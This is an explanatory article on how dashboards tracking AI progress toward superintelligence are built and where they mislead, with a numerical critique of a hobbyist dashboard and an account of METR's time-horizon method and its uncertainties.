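# Dashboards that track progress toward superintelligence: how they are built and where they mislead

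## What a progress tracker shows and how it is built

A progress tracker is a regularly updated page or publication that reports how far artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced toward a named milestone. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence (ASI), roughly AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A tracker that shows several measurements together is a dashboard. The headline may be a date, a percentage, an index value or the position of a clock hand.

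The makers of progress trackers range from individual hobbyists to institutes with full-time staff. Hobbyists run pages such as Singularity Tracker's *ASI Progress Dashboard* and *Tracking AI Progress*, a checklist of milestones from one author's published forecast. The business school IMD publishes a clock face called the *AI Safety Clock*. Research institutes such as METR and Epoch AI measure AI systems and the computing power behind them, and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool their users' predictions.

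IMD names the public, policymakers and business leaders as its audience. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is mainly for government planners. Language models largely drafted that report for the policy institute RAND, whose researchers checked it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues want planners to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their assumptions, such as AI systems finishing multi-week software projects unaided. A tracker can supply such observations. A bare probability is less useful to planners, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help them much in judging whether a given policy would change that chance.

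### The parts of a tracker

A tracker has a target (the milestone), one or more indicators (quantities that serve as signs of progress), a rule that combines the indicators into one figure, and a display. Trackers that forecast also have a rule that projects the figure forward. Not every maker writes these rules down.

Suppose a tracker follows two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. The best system scores 80% on one and 40% on the other, and both scores are rising by 10 points a year. The maker averages them to get 60%, treats 100% as the arrival of AGI and displays a countdown of four years. If the maker gives the 80% benchmark double weight, the average becomes 67% and the countdown drops by eight months, to three years and four months, even though no AI system has changed. Both countdowns are too short even by the tracker's own definition of AGI, because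 the benchmark at 40% needs six years to reach 100%. The average will rise more slowly once the other benchmark reaches 100% in two years, and the countdowns don't account for this.

### Five kinds of number

Some numbers on a tracker are closer to direct observation than others. The most direct are counts, such as the number of AI chips installed in a data centre. Firms keep many of these figures private, so outsiders often have to estimate them, but an inspector could in principle check. However, a count does not reliably indicate ability. Sarma and colleagues warn that the amount of computing that goes into a system does not determine what it can do.

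A score is the result of a test, such as the share of a benchmark's questions that a system answers correctly. It too is an observation, but only of performance on those questions under those conditions. Scores become less informative over time. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Test questions also leak into the data developers use to train new systems.

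An analyst gets an estimated quantity by fitting a model to counts or scores. Examples include composite indexes, time horizons and "effective compute". A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates effective compute by multiplying three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for algorithms that need less computing to reach the same performance. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to about 10. Effective compute can't be measured directly, and the factor for algorithms depends on which models and tests the analyst compares. The report cites estimates of that factor from 3 to 6.

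An extrapolation continues a fitted curve past the last data point. Ten more years of tenfold annual growth, for example, would make effective compute 10 billion times larger. Genewein and colleagues make this calculation but hedge it heavily, because it holds only if the trend continues.

A simulated or judged date is the tracker output farthest from observation. To simulate a date, a modeller writes down assumptions about how AI progress unfolds, draws values for the uncertain ones many times and collects the resulting arrival dates. A judged date is the year a person or panel names after looking at the evidence. IMD defends the use of judgement by arguing that combining independent assessments improves accuracy. That is a fair point where forecasters can learn from questions that have already been resolved, but Sarma and colleagues note that experts have no track record on the arrival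 of AGI.

These numbers become less reliable as they become more relevant to superintelligence. They range from chip counts, which are fairly solid but only loosely related to it, to judged dates for its arrival, which rest on little that a reader could check. Dashboards often print all five kinds of number in the same typeface. Singularity Tracker's page, for instance, shows a figure for computing power, an average benchmark score and a year for superintelligence together, and nothing in the layout indicates which figures are measurements.

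### Growth curves and probabilities

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, as when a score goes from 40 to 50 to 60. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period. For example, the computing used for the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to Genewein and colleagues, which compounds to roughly a millionfold. On a linear scale, where each gridline adds a fixed amount, a chart of that decade squeezes the first nine years into the bottom quarter and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each gridline multiplies by a fixed factor such as ten, the same data form a straight line. Both charts are accurate, but the steep rise on the linear chart would appear at the right-hand edge whatever year the chart ended, so it isn't evidence that the present is special.

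Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. Something that quadruples every year has a doubling time of six months. Doubling time stays constant under exponential growth, but under hyperbolic growth it shrinks as the quantity grows, and the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues regard sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption, because frictions in real systems typically bend such a curve into an S shape long before that date.

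Modest errors in a growth rate compound into large errors in an extrapolation. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute grows 22.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, and after ten years the two projections differ by a factor of about 1,000.

The median is the middle value of an ordered list. (A single forecaster's median date is the one by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.) The median of three forecasts, 2029, 2032 and 2060, is 2032, and it would stay there if the last forecast moved to 2160, so a median alone doesn't show the spread. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of hard mathematical problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

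A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that accounts for chance in the sampling. A system that solves 70 of 100 benchmark tasks scores 70%, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 79%, because another 100 similar tasks would have given a somewhat different score. The interval doesn't account for a badly chosen statistical model or for tasks that have little to do with the target.

A conditional probability covers only the futures in which some condition holds, while an unconditional probability covers all possible futures. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that superintelligence ever arrives and a conditional probability of 50% that it arrives before 2045 if it arrives at all. Her unconditional probability that it arrives before 2045 is 30%. A tracker that shows 2045 as her median date without stating the condition makes arrival by then look more likely than she thinks it is.

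### False precision

False precision means reporting a number more finely than the data and method can support. Genewein and colleagues avoid it by rounding 11.25 to "about 10", but a countdown in seconds is prone to it. Nobody knows how much effective compute superintelligence would require, but suppose it were exactly a thousand times today's level. Superintelligence would then arrive in three years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, in a little over two at 22.5-fold growth, and in five at fourfold growth. In seconds, these are about 95 million, 70 million and 158 million, which differ even in their first digit.

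Numbers set by judgment have the same problem, but there is no calculation in which readers could see it. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has kept since 1947, moved in January 2026 from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, according to The Independent's *‘Doomsday clock’ scientists give terrifying update about future of humanity*. No observation could show that 85 was right and 86 wrong. The Bulletin's experts defended an earlier one-second move as a "stark signal", and perhaps it works as one, but it is not a measurement. ASIBench, a hobbyist dashboard, grades individual AI skills with words such as "Emerging" and "Distant", then displays whole fields as "70% Complete" or "46% Complete". Someone has to decide how many points each word is worth before the grades can produce a percentage.

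A reader can check the precision of a calculated headline figure by changing an input within its known error and seeing which digits stay the same. When a panel sets the figure by judgment, the closest equivalent is to give a second panel the same evidence.

### Why the target is the hard part

Researchers don't agree on a scale for superintelligence, and better arithmetic can't make up for that in a tracker. Even AGI, the nearer milestone, has many definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as reproduced by METR, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Genewein and colleagues use a much lower standard, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and tests for it in ten domains, including reasoning, memory and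 perception. On its scale, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%.

The choice of milestone moves forecast dates by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor", which requires employers to also adopt the machines, was 2116. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the engineer is forecasting a capability and the economist is forecasting its consequences.

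*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is not a well-defined target because people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools. A dashboard maker can fix a reference group and a list of tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. This is workable, but the resulting percentage only measures performance on the listed tasks.

More test results may not settle the matter either. In 2023, researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. The term was still ambiguous in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" while calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In *OpenAI's AGI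 Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) takes these remarks together as proof that the term now serves marketing.

Sources disagree on what to call superintelligence. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a one-person tracker, reserves "ASI" for a machine at the level of an expert human in practically any field. Keep the Future Human uses "full" AGI for nearly the same standard, top expert level or above in essentially all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues would place a system that merely equals human experts between AGI and ASI. The same machine could therefore complete one countdown to superintelligence but not another.

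Their own bar for ASI is far higher. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Nobody could run that experiment. Their theoretical basis is the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. They use it only as a hypothetical scale and don't set thresholds for AGI and ASI. They can discuss possible paths without those thresholds, but a tracker needs them to report percentage progress.

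*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) attempts to supply one. For each family of tasks it takes the AI's average lead over a group of human experts and divides it by the standard error of that lead:

m = (AI average − expert average) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the lead from task to task and n is the number of tasks. Superintelligence requires m to exceed a threshold, such as 2, in every family, alongside conditions on self-improvement and coordination. This can be calculated, but the standard error shrinks as n grows. At a threshold of 2, the AI needs an average lead of 0.2 standard deviations with 100 tasks, but only 0.02 with 10,000 tasks. The margin test therefore detects a lead that is unlikely to be due to chance, which is a much weaker standard than "far exceeds".

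According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI has since proposed capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, which the company considers its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The proposal appeared in an essay published for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. It would give a tracker a continuous series, but no perplexity value inherently marks the start of superintelligence.

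*Frontier Watch* is an index from 0 to 1 for the share of the distance to superintelligence already covered. Its author concedes in the introductory post that this distance is "a contestable construct" and that the endpoint lacks a crisp definition. Most tracker makers substitute a target they can specify more closely, such as AGI under a stated definition, an AI system that can take over the work of programmers, or a set of benchmarks. Each substitute makes part of the question answerable, but the step from there to superintelligence is still an assumption.

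## The ASI Progress Dashboard: three indicators, six predictions and a countdown

The *ASI Progress Dashboard* is a single web page with three indicators, a short list of AI milestones, six dated predictions and a countdown to superintelligence. Its maker, Singularity Tracker, advertises "real-time updates" and says only that its method combines "real-world data and predictive models". The maker claims no authority for this hobby page, and nobody should hold it to the standard of a research institute. It is small enough that a reader can check nearly every number on it, which is seldom possible with larger trackers.

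A copy of the page from 21 March 2026 lists computing power, captioned "Available computing capacity for AI training", at 3.2 EFLOPS, up 125% in a year. Model complexity, captioned as the parameter count of the largest AI model, is listed at 1.75 trillion, up 85%. Task performance, captioned as an average benchmark score, is listed at 66.7%, up 15%. None of the three figures has a date or source next to it.

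The dashboard lists ten milestones, from the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997 to three results from 2025, though the maker's choice of what to include affects how closely the recent ones cluster. The predictions begin with human-level reasoning in specialised domains in 2025 and end with superintelligence in 2030. The countdown in this copy shows only "Calculating...", presumably a placeholder that the visitor's browser replaces with the time remaining.

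### Computing power

An exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) is 10^18 floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers train AI systems on clusters of specialised chips, and a cluster's peak speed is the peak speed of one chip times the number of chips.

The leading cluster in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. It had 200,000 NVIDIA chips, a mix of the H100 and the newer H200. For the H100, NVIDIA lists a speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, the number format that Pilz and colleagues use for their comparisons. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. A datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) puts the speed without the shortcut at half as much,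 so about 989 teraFLOPS. The arithmetic for 200,000 H100-class chips is then:

200,000 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.98 × 10^20 operations per second, or 198 exaFLOPS

Pilz and colleagues give a matching figure of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOPS for Colossus. That is about 62 times the 3.2 exaFLOPS that the dashboard gives for all "available" capacity a year later. About 3,200 H100s could supply 3.2 exaFLOPS.

The dashboard's number is too low even if its maker meant 64-bit arithmetic, the traditional measure for scientific supercomputers. Chips run more slowly in more precise number formats, but the lowest 64-bit figure in NVIDIA's datasheet, for the slowest version of the H100, is 24 teraFLOPS. At that speed, 200,000 H100s would reach 4.8 exaFLOPS, one and a half times the dashboard's number.

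The caption may also refer to the whole world's capacity, but then the gap is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 were equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, roughly 6,000 times what the dashboard shows. The largest single site on the day of the March copy, Meta's Prometheus, had the equivalent of about 490,000 H100s, about 150 times what the dashboard shows. Estimation error can't explain that 150-fold gap, because Epoch AI expects its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time.

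The most likely explanation is that the figure is old. Pilz and colleagues write that Colossus had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the American government machine that led in 2019, which puts Summit at just under 4 exaFLOPS. (A footnote in the paper gives Summit ten times as much, which doesn't fit that ratio.) So the dashboard's 2026 figure for computing power would have been slightly low even for the leading machine of 2019.

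The growth rate next to it is much more accurate. A rise of 125% a year means multiplying by 2.25. Pilz and colleagues find 2.5 for the leading machines, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports about 2.5 for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. A reader who checked only the growth rate would be reassured, although the level is wrong by a factor of 62. Fast growth also makes figures go out of date quickly. At the dashboard's own rate, a figure that nobody has updated for two years is too low by a factor of five.

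Even a current figure would be only a rough guide to what AI systems can do. ExaFLOPS measure a rate, like litres per minute, and the total computing that goes into a model also depends on how long the training run lasts and how fully the chips are used. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs average 40% of peak speed. They find that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned machines had ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, not counting experiments. A new data centre can therefore raise the indicator long before anyone trains a larger model, and may never lead to one. Better algorithms, which Genewein and colleagues credit with a threefold gain each year, could also improve AI without changing this indicator.

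### Parameter count

Parameters are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Their count was once a handy shorthand for how advanced a language model was. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and was far more capable than GPT-2 (2019), which had 1.5 billion.

Leading developers then stopped publishing parameter counts. OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4 in 2023, and Google and Anthropic have generally kept the sizes of their flagship models private. The count is still public for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can add up its parameters. An indicator labelled as the largest parameter count is therefore either the largest published count or a guess at an unpublished one.

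The dashboard doesn't name the model with 1.75 trillion parameters. The number matches Wu Dao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in 2021, and is close to unconfirmed estimates of GPT-4's size that circulated in 2023. If it came from Wu Dao, it was almost five years old by March 2026. At the stated growth of 85% a year, the largest model should by then have had more than 30 trillion parameters, so the parameter count and the growth rate can't both be current.

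Even a correct parameter count wouldn't rank models reliably. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. The two used about the same amount of computing, but Chinchilla trained on more than four times as much text. The best size for a model depends on how much data and computing its developer has, and building a bigger model without training it enough wastes computing.

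"Model complexity" could also mean either the total number of parameters in a model or the number it uses at a time. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", networks divided into parts, only a few of which run on any given piece of text. DeepSeek R1, which the dashboard lists as a milestone for its efficiency, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, a difference of a factor of 18.

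### An average of one benchmark

The dashboard's average benchmark score, 66.7%, is identical to a single result in its milestone list, where xAI's Grok 4 "achieves 66.7% on the ARC-AGI benchmark". ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The only other score on the page, 60.8% for OpenAI's o3, is also from ARC-AGI. The maker probably copied the Grok 4 score and called it an average, though an average of several benchmarks could also be 66.7% by coincidence.

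The score is a proper measurement. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the benchmark, tested Grok 4 independently on data that xAI couldn't access, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. But readers will take the score to cover more than ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same model scored roughly 16%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. These two results average about 41%.

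Adding more benchmarks would have changed the figure again. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Grok 4 beat several leading models on scientific reasoning but came fourth on HumanEval, a coding test.

The 66.7% wasn't the highest score on ARC-AGI-1 either. In December 2024 François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, announced 75.7% for o3, and 87.5% for a configuration with 172 times as much computing, in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced. The dashboard's 60.8% belongs to the version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025. A maker could reasonably count only released products, or set a limit on cost per task, and arrive at 66.7% by such a rule. But a reader who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether the "task performance" of AI went up or down between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2025. (By August 2026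 a released model, Grok 4.6, had also reached 87.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026).)

The dashboard shows growth of 15%, with no visible source for the figure. The rise from o3's 60.8% to Grok 4's 66.7% is 5.9 percentage points, or about 10% in relative terms.

The three indicators also seem to describe different years. The computing figure would fit 2019, the parameter count perhaps 2021 or 2023, and the benchmark score July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Because the dashboard shows them side by side and promises real-time updates, they look like readings taken on the same day. The maker could have prevented this in a few minutes by adding an "as of" date beside each number.

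### From the indicators to a date

The maker publishes no formula that connects the three indicators to the year 2030 or to the countdown. The page does not define superintelligence precisely enough to test, and it gives no level of computing, parameters or benchmark performance at which superintelligence would begin. An unpublished formula might still exist, and one way to look for it is to extrapolate the dashboard's numbers and see whether anything notable happens in 2030.

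The benchmark score reaches 100% too early, in mid-2028 if it gains 15 percentage points a year or early 2029 if it grows by 15% of its value each year. A perfect score on a puzzle test would also still fall short of superintelligence. The parameter count passes 20 trillion in 2030, but nobody knows what parameter count, if any, would indicate superintelligence.

Computing power gives the clearest result. At 125% growth a year, 3.2 exaFLOPS in March 2026 becomes about 154 exaFLOPS by the end of 2030. If the maker's model predicts superintelligence in 2030 because computing power crosses some threshold that year, the threshold can't be higher than 154 exaFLOPS. Colossus already had 198 exaFLOPS in March 2025, so with the correct input the same model would have put superintelligence in the past.

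Either the date doesn't depend on the computing figure, or it depends on it in a way that the facts have already refuted. The first seems much more likely. The maker probably chose 2030 by judgement and placed the indicators next to it. There is nothing wrong with that, but a visitor who reads about "predictive models" above a running countdown will assume that a calculation produced the date.

*Singularity Forecaster*, another small page, shows that a hobbyist can do better than this without much more data. It runs 3,000 Monte Carlo simulations with varying assumptions and plots the years in which AGI and superintelligence arrive. On its capability scale, AGI begins at 10 and superintelligence at 1,000. These thresholds are hard to defend, since no one has a scale on which superintelligence is a hundred times AGI, and running a doubtful model 3,000 times doesn't make it more reliable. But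 the chart shows the thresholds, so a visitor who thinks 1,000 is too low can dispute that number. The page also displays the range that contains the middle 80% of the simulated paths and tests how much each assumption matters. It labels its outputs in the form "P(ASI ≤ 2030)", meaning the probability that superintelligence arrives by 2030. The *ASI Progress Dashboard* has no such label on its probabilities, which is an important omission.

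### Two readings of the six confidences

Each of the six predictions has a year and a "confidence". The maker doesn't explain whether a confidence is the prediction's overall probability or its probability if the earlier predictions have come true. The last column of the table uses the second meaning and shows the confidences multiplied together.

| Year | Prediction | Confidence shown | Chance that this and all earlier steps happen on time, if the figures are successive |
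|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Human-level reasoning in specialised domains | 95% | 95% |
| 2026 | Autonomous agents in real-world environments | 85% | 81% |
| 2027 | General problem-solving at human level | 75% | 61% |
| 2028 | Self-improving AI systems | 70% | 42% |
| 2029 | Artificial general intelligence | 65% | 28% |
| 2030 | Artificial superintelligence | 59% | 16% |

If the confidences are separate probabilities, the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 59%, with no multiplication needed. Multiplying them would be valid only if the six events were independent, and they aren't. For example, an AI system that can improve itself makes AGI more likely.

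If each confidence assumes that the earlier predictions have come true, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.59, or about 16%. The chance of superintelligence by 2030 would be at least that high, because it could still arrive by then if an earlier prediction missed its date.

The wording favours the separate reading, since nothing on the page mentions a condition. But if superintelligence by 2030 requires AGI by 2029, that reading commits the maker to a 91% chance (59 divided by 65) of superintelligence by 2030 given AGI by 2029. Some people do expect AI to improve itself fast enough to make that step in about a year, but the claim is among the most disputed in the field, and readers would find it here only by comparing the two percentages. The successive reading is far more cautious, giving the same step a probability of 59%.

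The countdown is ambiguous in the same way. If it runs to 2030 and the separate reading is right, superintelligence is more likely than not to have arrived when it reaches zero. If the successive reading is right, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the six predictions will have failed by then. The display would look the same in both cases. It also matters whether "2030" means the first day of the year or the last.

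Printing 59% instead of 60% suggests more precision than either reading can support. The maker could test the judgement behind such numbers by checking each prediction when its date passes, but the page has no resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a prediction came true. In March 2026 the page still showed the 2025 prediction at 95% and did not say whether it had come true. Its wording, human-level reasoning in specialised domains, is so loose that Deep Blue, the first entry in the page's list of milestones, arguably satisfied it in 1997.

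## METR's time horizon: a measured series that depends on a model

METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI systems work without human help. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors search its chart of time horizons for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

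Unlike the maker of the *ASI Progress Dashboard*, METR publishes its method, code and data, so outsiders can redo the calculation. METR observes how long people take on a fixed set of tasks and whether AI systems pass or fail them. It then estimates each system's horizon from a fitted curve. Any date for a future horizon is an extrapolation from a line through those estimates.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

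*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

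METR first times skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, whom it pays to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

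METR then runs each AI system on every task about eight times, inside software that lets it run commands and use tools, and scores each run automatically as a pass or a fail. Success generally falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as t grows. When t equals h, p is 1/2. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

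To get a confidence interval, METR randomly resamples the task families, then the tasks within those families, then the runs of those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The interval therefore accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for errors in the human times.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the chart, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

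### Two horizons for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On METR's original task suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Both numbers come from the same curve. Solving the formula for the task length at which success reaches 80% gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With the 50% horizon h at 289 minutes and the 80% horizon at 27, β is about 0.585. At that slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about two thirds. The odds are even at 289 minutes and fall to 2 to 3, a 40% chance, at 578 minutes. Reaching an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, requires halving the task length about 3.4 times, from 289 minutes to 27. With a steeper slope of β = 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 72 minutes.

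Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of earlier systems were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap is a factor of almost 11. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that success falls with task length because an AI system runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute the task would take a human. A constant risk would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's fitted curve is much shallower, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones than a constant risk would produce.

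Because the slope is shallow, a company could fix its model's careless mistakes and see the headline number, the 50% horizon, go down. METR (2026) demonstrated this in March with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve shallow, which keeps it higher for long tasks.

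METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. The formula would give about seven seconds for Claude Opus 4.5, but this number would mean very little. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect system couldn't reach 99%.

### How far a single value can move

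On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting code. The code had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR then tested how other defensible choices would change its results. Fitting different curve shapes lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out METR's public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR attributes the drop mainly to a handful of optimisation problems at which the model is especially good.

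The human times are noisy as well. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times probably rank that high partly because someone overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR warns against relying on it.

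Most of these alternatives give lower estimates, so recent 50% horizons are more likely to be too high than too low as measurements on this suite. The alternative estimates mostly stay within the published intervals, which are wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than any of these alternatives, often a factor of two in each direction. A 20% difference between two models' horizons is noise and doesn't justify ranking one above the other.

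### From a line of models to a date

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Exponential growth fitted their data better than linear or hyperbolic growth did.

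The slope of the trend line is more reliable than any single horizon because many errors affect all models alike. If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the line would shift without changing slope. A forecast from that line would be too early by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at 207 days per doubling. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope, and few long tasks have human timings. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

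In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The new suite raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131, although the AI systems themselves were no better than before. The two fits used slightly different sets of models, but the main cause of the drop was the change of tasks.

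The doubling time also depends on where the fit begins. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and extends the trend by 3.8 doublings to 167 hours, a month of full-time work. The dates in the table are calculated from this extrapolation and are not METR's forecasts.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
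| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |

The choice of fitting window alone moves the date by 13 months. A short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but it contains few models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their fit for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven. The starting value adds more uncertainty. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours in November 2027 starting from the low end, or in July 2026 starting from the high end. METR calculated all three doubling times before the March fix. The fix should lengthen them somewhat, since it lowered the estimated horizons of the strongest models and tended to raise those of the weakest.

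Equal distances on the chart may not be equal gains in ability either. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) instead estimates this relationship from the data, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

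The leading models of 2023 and early 2024 were inside that easy stretch, so trends fitted from those models onward may exaggerate the pace. But the stretch can't explain all of the rapid growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was already past it with a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes on the same suite nine months later, which is a doubling about every 113 days.

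People who reuse METR's series can easily leave out some of its uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to 2,000 hours, a full working year. Its date ranges include the uncertainty from which models are in the fit but not from which tasks METR chose, which METR considers the larger source of error. The paper also leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours. This removes unreliable values, but they belong to the strongest recent models, so leaving them out probably makes the fitted trend slower. Simulations of when superintelligence will arrive also use the series and have the same two problems.

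So far, forecasts based on the longest window have been too slow. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend since 2019 to a 167-hour horizon in mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. They cautioned that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which the range left out. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

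### At the edge of the task suite

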